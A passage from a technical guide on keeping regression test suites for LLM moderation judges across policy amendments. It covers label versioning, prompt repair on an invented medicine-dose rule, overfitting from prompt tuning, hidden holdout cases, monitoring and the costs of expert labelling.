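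The scores suggest that they didn't. If a fifth of the labels change and a judge learns nothing about it, the judge keeps roughly four fifths of its correct answers and gains a few by luck. Four fifths of Class-RAG's 78.6% is 62.9%, and four fifths of the fine-tuned model's 76.6% is 61.3%. Their actual scores of 66.1% and 65.6% are only slightly higher. (This is a rough check, because recall averaged over four levels isn't the same as the share of correct answers.)

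CaseLaw had the corrected labels for its library. If the changes were spread evenly, that took about 8,000 new expert labels. The experiment shows that a system of precedents can adapt to a policy change once people have relabelled the precedents, but not that this works better than retraining a classifier on the same 8,000 labels. The judge with the policy in its prompt was also a fairly small model, Qwen3.5-35B-A3B, and a stronger one might have done better.

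The results also don't separate the posts whose labels changed from the rest, so they can't show whether a method lost points by ignoring the amendment or by getting worse on posts whose labels stayed the same.

Library size would be an obstacle for the company with the medicine rule, since CaseLaw's average F1 score fell from 83.8% to 64.0% when it had 1,000 precedents instead of 40,000. The content would be another obstacle because the 20 mg and 80 mg replies would lie close together, as with Pinterest's clusters, so mostly the same precedents would vote on both. Precedents are better suited to policies about tone and intent, where examples are easier to collect than definitions are to write.

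### Training a judge on contradictory policies

Another approach is to train a judge on examples that it can label correctly only by using the policy. Chakrabarti and colleagues call their version contradictory example training. They trained CoPE on the same content under many policies that classify it differently, with the correct label for each. A post might violate a hate speech policy that bans slights against many groups but be acceptable under one that bans only threats against a few. A model that learns only a general notion of hate speech will get one of the two wrong.

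For each of seven subjects, the team wrote a moderate policy and four variants that ranged from very permissive to very strict. For some subjects, they also made three to five smaller variations of each policy, for example by removing one protected group, which gave 15 to 25 policies per subject. The method depends on the clear policies that binocular labelling was meant to produce, because the model can do well on a vague policy by guessing what people generally disapprove of.

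CoPE reached an F1 score of 91% on hate speech, with policies and posts it had not seen in training. The much larger GPT-4o reached 87%. This is good evidence that CoPE can apply new policies, but an F1 score doesn't show whether a verdict changes when one clause of the policy changes. Chakrabarti and colleagues acknowledge that the field had no well-defined measure of steerability.

The successor's May 2026 model card, Zentropi's *CoPE-B-A4B*, reports an average F1 score of 0.81 over seven subjects, compared with 0.78 for GPT-5.4, but scores varied widely by subject. On drugs, the subject closest to the medicine rule, the new CoPE scored 0.76, level with GPT-5.4 but below Claude Opus 4.6 at 0.87. Gemma 4, the model it was built from, scored 0.81 on drugs without the special training. On sexual content, the new CoPE scored 0.81, down from its predecessor's 0.95.

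Zentropi says better-matched policies can make up the loss on sexual content, and advises customers to adjust their old policies when they move to the new model. It has promised a separate steerability benchmark, but the card doesn't include one. CoPE answers with a single digit, so a team repairing prompts has no explanations to read when the model gets something wrong.

### Choosing a remedy

The costs and risks below are rough estimates for a company like the one in the example.

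| Remedy | Suits | Cost and speed | Risk to stable cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clearer clause | Flips that spread to near cases | A few hours | Moderate, because the judge rereads the whole prompt |
| Worked examples | Missing flips, and lines that are hard to describe | A few hours, plus slightly longer prompts | Moderate; the judge may copy the examples too broadly |
| Neutral labels | Missing flips caused by training | Less than an hour | High, because the question changes for every case |
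| Precedents | Policies about tone and intent | Thousands of expert labels and weeks of work, then days per amendment | Low for unrelated content, high for cases that differ by one detail |
| A model trained like CoPE | A judge that ignores one amendment after another | Days to try a released model, months to train one | High, because every verdict comes from a new model |
| Human review | Severe errors, while other repairs go on | Starts at once, but costs money every day | Low |

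Clarifying the clause is usually the best first repair, because it takes little effort and also helps the people who apply the policy. It can still make results worse, as Simpson and colleagues' rewrite of the spacecraft prompt did, so even a small repair needs a full rerun of the tests.

The results from Xiaohongshu offer some support for putting worked examples in the prompt. Before the policy change, adding similar labelled posts raised recall from 49.8% to 64.9%. Afterwards, when some of those labels were out of date, the gain shrank from 15 percentage points to less than eight. Examples in a judge prompt therefore need checking at every amendment.

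Neutral labels are more useful as a test than as a permanent repair. If the verdicts that should have flipped do so as soon as the labels become "1" and "2", the judge's training is probably the obstacle. But neutral labels are risky in a live service, because they helped in eight comparisons and reduced performance to chance in a ninth.

Human review costs less when an amendment only loosens the policy, as version 2 does. The old judge can still decide first. Any reply it allows goes out, because version 2 forbids nothing that version 1 allowed. If it blocks a reply, the new judge gives a second verdict, and a person checks only the replies that the new judge would release. An overdose that the new judge wrongly allows reaches a user only if the reviewer also misses it. Checking 1,000 replies a day at two minutes each would take more than 33 hours of reviewers' time a day, so most companies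 could afford it only for a while.

### Repairing the medicine-dose judge

The company begins with the 28 near cases that the judge wrongly allows. In 19 of them, the judge's explanation counts a number from the overdose warning as part of the leaflet's range. In six, the judge checks a single dose but does not add up the day's total. The other three have nothing obvious in common. When the team deletes the overdose warning and reruns the 19 cases, 17 go back to "violation", so the judge is treating "the range printed in the leaflet" as "any amount printed in the leaflet".

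That calls for a clearer clause. The policy's owner replaces the exemption with this one:

*A dose is exempt only if the total for one day lies between the lowest and highest daily dose that the leaflet recommends for the person taking the medicine. Amounts that the leaflet mentions for any other reason, such as a warning about overdose, do not count.*

The experts confirm that the new text changes none of their version 2 labels. The words "only if" leave open the contested question of taking a whole day's dose at once, which the pharmacist has not yet answered. The team then reruns all 1,000 cases three times.

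| Result | First version 2 prompt | With the clearer clause | With two worked examples as well |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expected-flip cases correct, out of 60 | 48 | 49 | 56 |
| Near cases correct, out of 150 | 105 | 131 | 130 |
| Remote cases correct, out of 750 | 696 | 697 | 695 |
| Severe cases broken in any run | 1 | 0 | 0 |

The clause brings the judge's accuracy on the near cases almost back to that of the old judge, which got 132 of them right. It barely improves accuracy on the expected flips. The judge gets 49 of those 60 right, or about 82%, which is still below the 90% the company requires for release.

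The judge blocks the remaining 11 replies for a different reason. It applies the oven-temperature rule correctly, and when the team renames the labels "1" and "2", eight of the 11 verdicts change. The judge can apply the exemption but is biased toward blocking replies that state a prescription dose. The team restores the original labels and adds two worked examples about another medicine, whose leaflet gives a range of 10 to 30 mg a day. A reply that states 15 mg is allowed, and one that states 35 mg is a violation. Given only the first example, the judge might learn to allow doses in general. The team writes new examples because a case copied from the suite could no longer be used as a test.

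The judge now gets 56 of the 60 expected-flip cases right and passes all four release rules. Because the team wrote the clause after reading these failures, it also has the experts label 40 new near cases about other medicines. The team releases the judge only after the repair has worked on those too.

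## Maintaining the suite over many amendments

By the time the company releases its repaired judge, it has edited the medicine rule twice, relabelled hundreds of cases and added two worked examples to the judge prompt. More amendments will follow, and a score from this suite will be useful next year only if the team can tell which versions of the policy, labels and judge produced it.

### Three linked versions

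The policy, the labels and the judge (its prompt and its model) each need their own version number because they change at different times. The clearer clause about leaflet doses changed the policy and the prompt but no labels, and the worked examples changed only the prompt. *PromptOps* (2026), a paper on improving judge prompts, describes datasets and prompts as coupled, since new cases lead to new prompts and new prompts expose new failures. The team should therefore store all three version numbers with every result. Dobi and colleagues at Pinterest store these for each daily run, along with the judge's outputs and the cost, so they can search old records to investigate an odd figure.

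New labels go next to the old ones and never replace them. Here is an invented history of the reply "The usual dose is 20 mg a day" through two amendments and a reversal:

| Policy version | Date | Change to the medicine rule | Correct verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | January 2026 | None | Violation |
| 2 | March 2026 | Exempts doses within the leaflet's range | No violation |
| 2.1 | April 2026 | Clearer wording, same meaning | No violation |
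| 3 | July 2026 | The exemption applies only if the reply also tells users to follow their own prescription | Violation |
| 4 | October 2026 | Removes the July condition | No violation |

Version 4 has the same text as version 2.1. Because the team kept its April labels instead of overwriting them in July, it can restore them in October and ask the experts to label only the cases added since. The team should still check whether any facts have changed. If the manufacturer has lowered the maximum dose since April, some of the labels are wrong even though the policy text is the same. The team should also rerun the judge on the full suite, since the provider may have changed the model.

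Corrections need a separate kind of entry. When an expert mislabeled a case under version 2, the team adds a corrected version 2 label with a date, a name and a reason, and leaves the wrong label visible. Otherwise nobody can later explain why the old judge's score changed.

### Adding and retiring cases

Every confirmed error in the live service should become a test case, whether the judge missed a violation or raised a false alarm. At Pinterest, experts study widely viewed items that the judge marks as violations on several days in a row. Dobi and colleagues write that an unclear rule leads to a clearer policy, a new kind of abuse leads to new enforcement, and a mistake by the judge goes into the golden set.

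Cases added because the current judge got them wrong make comparisons unfair to that judge. If 40 of them join the suite, the current judge will score close to zero on them, and almost any replacement will do better. The replacement may make just as many errors on other replies that nobody has collected. The team can use the source field in each record to report these cases separately when it compares the two judges.

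If ten users report the same reply, the team should merge the reports into one case and record how many there were. Otherwise a single mistake counts ten times. Similar replies that state 40 mg and 45 mg are separate cases because the rule treats the two doses differently.

The team should remove a case from the suite only for a stated reason. Good reasons are that the policy no longer covers the content, that nobody can recover the context a verdict now depends on, or that the company must delete a user's data. The team shouldn't remove a case because the judge keeps failing it or because experts find it annoying. It should keep the record of a removed case unless the law requires deletion, since a policy reversal may make the case relevant again.

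### Approving changes without reading them

Web developers can use snapshot testing instead of writing expected results by hand. A tool saves whatever the program produces and compares later outputs with the saved copy. When an output differs, the developer either fixes the program or tells the tool to save the new output as correct. Fujita, Tomizawa and colleagues (2026), in *On the Effectiveness of Snapshot Testing*, planted small bugs in 51 projects. Ordinary tests caught a median of 28.8% of the bugs, and ordinary and snapshot tests together caught 36.5%.

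The weakness of snapshot testing is that approving a new output is much easier than reading it. Fujita and colleagues asked 60 developers with snapshot testing experience about the problems they faced. Seventeen said the results were hard to review, and ten said it was easy to overlook a problem or update a snapshot by accident. One wrote that large snapshots end up "being ignored or updated without thought". In *Understanding Snapshot Testing in Practice*, Cruz (2024) reviewed 50 blog posts and other practitioners' documents and found that several authors gave the same warning. Thoughtworks' *Snapshot testing only* warns that relying on snapshots alone encourages developers to delete and regenerate them.

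This evidence shows that the problem is familiar, but not how often updates go unread. Only about 5% of the developers invited to the survey gave usable answers, and they may not be typical. Developers often have the chance to accept an update without reading it, since an earlier study that Fujita and colleagues cite found that 8.2% of commits (saved sets of code changes) updated snapshot files.

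Taking the same shortcut with a judge can put its mistakes into the answer key. Under the first version 2 prompt, the judge changed its verdict to "no violation" on 70 replies. It was right about the 42 that gave leaflet doses and wrong about the 28 that still broke the rule. An engineer who accepted all 70 verdicts as the new labels would have added 28 wrong labels, and the judge would then have scored 100% on those 70 cases.

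Of the 50 documents that Cruz reviewed, 13 recommend looking at snapshot changes during code review and seven recommend keeping snapshots small. *Snapshot Testing*, from the documentation for the popular tool Jest, describes a mode that shows the developer one failed snapshot at a time. A golden set needs stricter rules because its labels are supposed to come from experts. The software that stores it should not have a button for copying the judge's verdicts into the labels. An expert should enter each label change and the reason for it, and a second person should read the changes in small batches.

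### Tuning prompts on the suite

Even a correct answer key becomes less useful when engineers keep adjusting the prompt until the score rises. Some edits score well only because they happen to suit the cases in the suite. Engineers keep those edits and drop the ones that happen to score badly, so the prompt gradually fits the suite better than it fits live traffic. This overfitting can occur even when nobody is trying to cheat.

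Suppose an engineer writes 20 prompts that are all equally good. Each would judge 85% of leaflet doses correctly in the long run, below the 90% that the company requires. On the 60 expected-flip cases, chance alone gives each prompt's score a standard deviation of:

√(0.85 × 0.15 / 60) = 4.6 percentage points

The highest of 20 random draws from a bell curve averages 1.87 standard deviations above the mean, which would inflate the best prompt's score by about 1.87 × 4.6 = 8.6 points. The exact figure is about 8 points because no score can exceed 100%. The engineer would therefore typically report about 93% for a prompt whose true score is 85%. There is about a 98% chance that at least one of the 20 prompts reaches 90%.

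This calculation assumes that the prompts make their errors independently. Real prompts are often rewrites of each other and fail on many of the same cases, which reduces the inflation from chance. If every pair of prompts differed in correctness on only 10% of cases, the inflation would be about 5 points. A larger suite would also reduce it, to about 2 points with 960 cases and independent errors.

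Hu and Tang (2026) measured this effect in *The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops*. They had small Qwen models rewrite their own instructions for tasks such as sorting questions and solving maths problems, and kept a rewrite whenever it scored better on a fixed set of cases. With 16 cases in the set, the final score on them was 13 to 20 points higher than accuracy on 600 unseen cases. With 256 cases, the gap was 1 to 5 points.

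Mitra and Mahmud (2026), in *Beyond Aggregate Accuracy*, found a smaller gap when GPT-5 revised prompts for two other models. Over 17 runs, accuracy rose by an average of 7.9 points on the cases used to choose the prompt and 5.2 points on unseen cases. Accuracy on the cases used to choose the prompt improved in 12 runs, but in three of those it fell on the unseen cases.

Other evidence on reusing test sets is more reassuring. Researchers have reused the image collections CIFAR-10 and ImageNet for years, and models score up to 15% lower on newly collected test sets, but *On Hyperparameter Tuning on the Test Set* (2026) cites work that attributes most of the drop to differences between the old and new images. *What Fits (Into Few Tokens) Doesn't Overfit* (2026) also notes that reusing benchmarks often causes less overfitting than worst-case theory predicts. In *Measuring the sensitivity of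 LLM-based structured extraction* (2026), developers refined prompts for reading hospital notes on a set of 150 notes. Agreement between the prompts was almost the same on another 150 notes, which the developers had set aside and used only once.

Test set size probably explains much of the difference. The image test sets contain thousands of items, while a safety team may tune its prompt on the 60 cases around one amendment. Tuning on so few cases is closer to the conditions in which Hu and Tang found large gaps.

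Pinterest's practice carries some of this risk. Tian and colleagues describe engineers editing a prompt and retesting it on a fixed golden set until it reaches a target. A score reached this way is likely to be somewhat too high. Pinterest has some protection because it also sends a random part of each day's sample to human reviewers, and engineers can't have tuned a prompt on content that didn't exist yet.

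### Hidden cases and a limit on looks

The simplest remedy is to hide part of the suite. *A Data Quality-Driven View of MLOps* (2021) recommends either using a final test set only once or hiding it completely from the developers.

Hiding the cases doesn't help much if developers see every score. *Generalization in Adaptive Data Analysis and Holdout Reuse* (Dwork, Feldman and colleagues, 2015) showed this with random data. The researchers gave each of 20,000 items 10,000 random numbers and a label chosen by coin toss, so no method could predict the labels better than 50% of the time. They used half the items for training and held back the rest. Then they selected the numbers that seemed to predict the label in both halves and combined 500 of them into a classifier. It scored over 63% on the held-back half because they had already used that half to choose the numbers.

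The paper's solution, Thresholdout, puts a program between the analyst and the held-back data. The analyst works freely on the training data and submits a result for checking. If the result's scores on the training and held-back data are close, the program reports only that they are close. If they differ by more than a threshold, it returns the held-back score with random noise added. In the experiment with random labels, this prevented the false 63%. The paper's mathematical guarantee would need more than two million held-back cases for a margin of 5 points, so a safety suite can't rely on it. But a safety team can follow the same principle of revealing as little as possible about the held-back data.

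Renggli, Karlaš and colleagues (2019), in *Continuous Integration of Machine Learning Models with ease.ml/ci*, set a limit on the number of looks. Their system tests each new model and tells developers only whether it passed. After H tests there are 2^H possible sequences of passes and fails, and each could lead the developers to a different next model. The test set has to be large enough to give the right answer for all of them:

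n = (H × ln 2 − ln δ) / (2ε²)

Here n is the number of cases, ε the margin of error and δ the permitted chance of a wrong answer. For 32 looks and a δ of 0.0001, the formula gives about 6,300 cases at a margin of 5 points and about 157,000 at a margin of 1 point. When the permitted looks run out, the system signals that a new test set is needed, and the developers can use the old one for their own work.

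Replacing the set as soon as a model passes requires fewer cases. Until then the developers have seen only fails, so there are H possible histories instead of 2^H, and the 32 looks require about 2,500 cases.

If the company hides 300 cases and accepts a 5% chance of error, the same reasoning gives a margin of about 7 points for one look and 13 for ten. If the team replaces the hidden cases after the first pass, the margin for ten looks is about 9 points. These are worst-case figures, but they support allowing only two or three looks per amendment.

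The engineers could use the open cases to repair the prompt. A colleague would run the hidden cases only on release candidates and report a pass or fail for each group. After the release, the hidden cases would join the open ones, and the experts would label new cases to replace them. Hu and Tang found that 64 unused cases were enough to remove the average bias from a reported gain, although any single estimate was still off by about 6 points.

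Both cases of a minimal pair should go on the same side of the split, because an engineer who has seen the 40 mg reply has practically seen the 45 mg one. A random 30% of the suite would contain only about 18 of the 60 expected-flip cases, so each error would move the score on those cases by more than 5 percentage points. The experts should therefore write extra hidden cases for each amendment.

Test cases should not appear as examples in the judge prompt or be shown to a model that writes prompts. Mitra and Mahmud measured 95.3% accuracy on the test cases when the prompt-writing model had seen them and 73.4% when it had not. If a case would make an ideal example, the team can move it from the scored suite to the prompt.

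### Pinterest's two monitoring tracks

A judge also needs monitoring between amendments, when nobody is editing anything. Tian and colleagues describe two tracks at Pinterest.

Pinterest checks for changes in content by testing the judge on new cases each time it adds them to the golden set. A large drop in the judge's score starts an investigation and may lead to a new prompt. To check for system faults, Pinterest regularly reruns the same model and prompt on the version of the golden set it used to establish the judge's original score. Since neither the cases nor the judge's settings have changed, a significant difference points to a software bug, a change in a dependency, or unstable model output.

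The suite needs both a fixed set of cases and one that changes constantly. A fixed set alone would never test the judge on new slang such as "two blues a day". With only a changing set, the score would drop both when new slang spreads and when a software update cuts off the last page of the policy, so the team couldn't tell whether the cases had got harder or the judge had got worse.

Renggli and colleagues' system keeps the test set fixed and changes the model. To detect changes in content, they suggest keeping the model fixed and changing the test set.

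A drop in performance on Pinterest's new cases is still hard to interpret, because the company selects content unlike what the golden set already contains, which may be harder to judge even if nothing has changed on the platform. It would be fairer to compare each new batch with earlier new batches, or to include a random sample of traffic in each one.

Overfitting does little harm to the fixed track. Even if the score is too high because engineers have tuned the prompt on those cases, it should stay equally high as long as the system works. The team can therefore use old hidden cases in this track. It needs a new baseline after each amendment because some of the correct verdicts have changed.

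### Late corrections and new experts

Teams find some label errors only after a release. Suppose an expert finds in September that six of the 150 near labels were wrong in April. Correcting them could change the judge's score on those cases by up to 4 percentage points, and the release rule allowed a loss of only 5. The team should rescore the April run with the corrected labels and check whether the judge would still have passed. It should also review other cases labelled under the same clause by the expert who made the errors, because people tend to repeat a misunderstanding.

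Experts also leave, and their successors may read the same rule differently. If a former expert didn't count "half a tablet" as a specific dose and a new one does, the answer key will drift even though the policy hasn't changed. Before new experts start, they should label about 100 old cases without seeing the existing labels. The policy's owner should then settle any disagreements, without automatically favoring the older label or the more senior person, and clarify the policy where both readings are reasonable. Repeating the exercise every year with the whole team shows whether experts still agree with their own earlier verdicts.

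### What a year of labelling costs

Here is an estimate for the invented company, assuming four amendments a year like the one to the medicine rule:

| Work | Cases to label per year |
|---|---|
| Relabelling 350 existing cases for each amendment | 1,400 |
| Writing 60 new cases for each amendment and labelling them under both versions | 480 |
| Confirmed errors from the live service, ten a month | 120 |
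| Fresh hidden cases | 300 |
| Blind relabelling of old cases | 100 |
| Total | 2,400 |

Two experts who spend two minutes on each case need 2,400 × 2 × 2 = 9,600 minutes, or 160 hours. If they disagree on a tenth of the cases and discuss each of those for ten minutes, that adds 80 hours between them. The total of 240 hours is six working weeks for one person and costs $14,400 at an assumed $60 an hour. Running the full judge 20 times would cost about $1,000 at the lower price assumed earlier.

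Renggli and colleagues considered 30,000 to 60,000 labels for every 32 tests reasonable for many of their users, but they assumed each label takes two seconds. At two minutes each, 30,000 labels would take one policy expert 1,000 hours. A safety team therefore can't get the strictest statistical guarantees and has to test against the set less often and accept wider margins of error. People have to make the final labels because a golden set exists to check language models, even though those models could label much more cheaply. Dobi and colleagues report that using language models cut the cost per label by about 95% in Pinterest's daily measurements.

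The experts who label cases also have to read or watch harmful material. Dobi and colleagues leave most labelling to the model and reserve human review for targeted checks by trained professionals, with safeguards for their wellbeing. A regression suite adds to the burden because the same experts may have to review the same disturbing cases after each amendment. Merging duplicates and relabelling only the cases that an amendment could affect reduce this repeated exposure. The company can also blur images by default, limit the hours spent on severe content and let experts decline certain subjects. It can't keep material that is illegal to possess, so a suite may have to leave out some of the worst content.

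### Publishing a suite

Few small companies can spare 240 hours of expert time a year, which is one argument for sharing. ROOST, an organisation that promotes open safety tools, hosts "policy packs", policies that community members publish for others to use. They include OpenAI's policies on teen safety and the Christchurch Call Foundation's policy on terrorist and violent extremist content. The packs differ in structure, so ROOST advises users to check that a pack works with their setup.

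A policy alone doesn't show whether a judge follows it. According to ROOST, safety practitioners often complain about the lack of reliable benchmarks, and testing is harder still for judges that accept any policy. A policy pack that included labelled cases would let a small company test its judge on the first day. If it also included the labels for earlier versions of the policy, researchers could study how well judges follow real amendments. Outsiders could also find label errors that the original experts missed.

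Publication also has risks, however. AI companies may collect the cases as training data, and future judges could then score well through memorisation. HateCheck has been public since 2020, so the models that researchers tested on it in 2026 may have been trained on it. *Gaming Without an Attacker* (2026) points to computerised exams, where examiners control how often each question appears, and warns that a test item stops measuring what it should once the system being optimised can identify it. People who want to evade the judge could also study the cases to learn what it allows and what it flags. Publishing some cases would expose private conversations or dangerous material, such as instructions for causing harm.

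A company can avoid most of these problems by publishing the policy, the labelling guidelines and a set of retired or newly written cases, while keeping the current hidden cases private. Renggli and colleagues hand their used test sets to the developers, and a company could similarly release its own used sets to the public. It would first have to remove personal data and dangerous details, and the experts would have to check that the labels are still correct for the edited cases.
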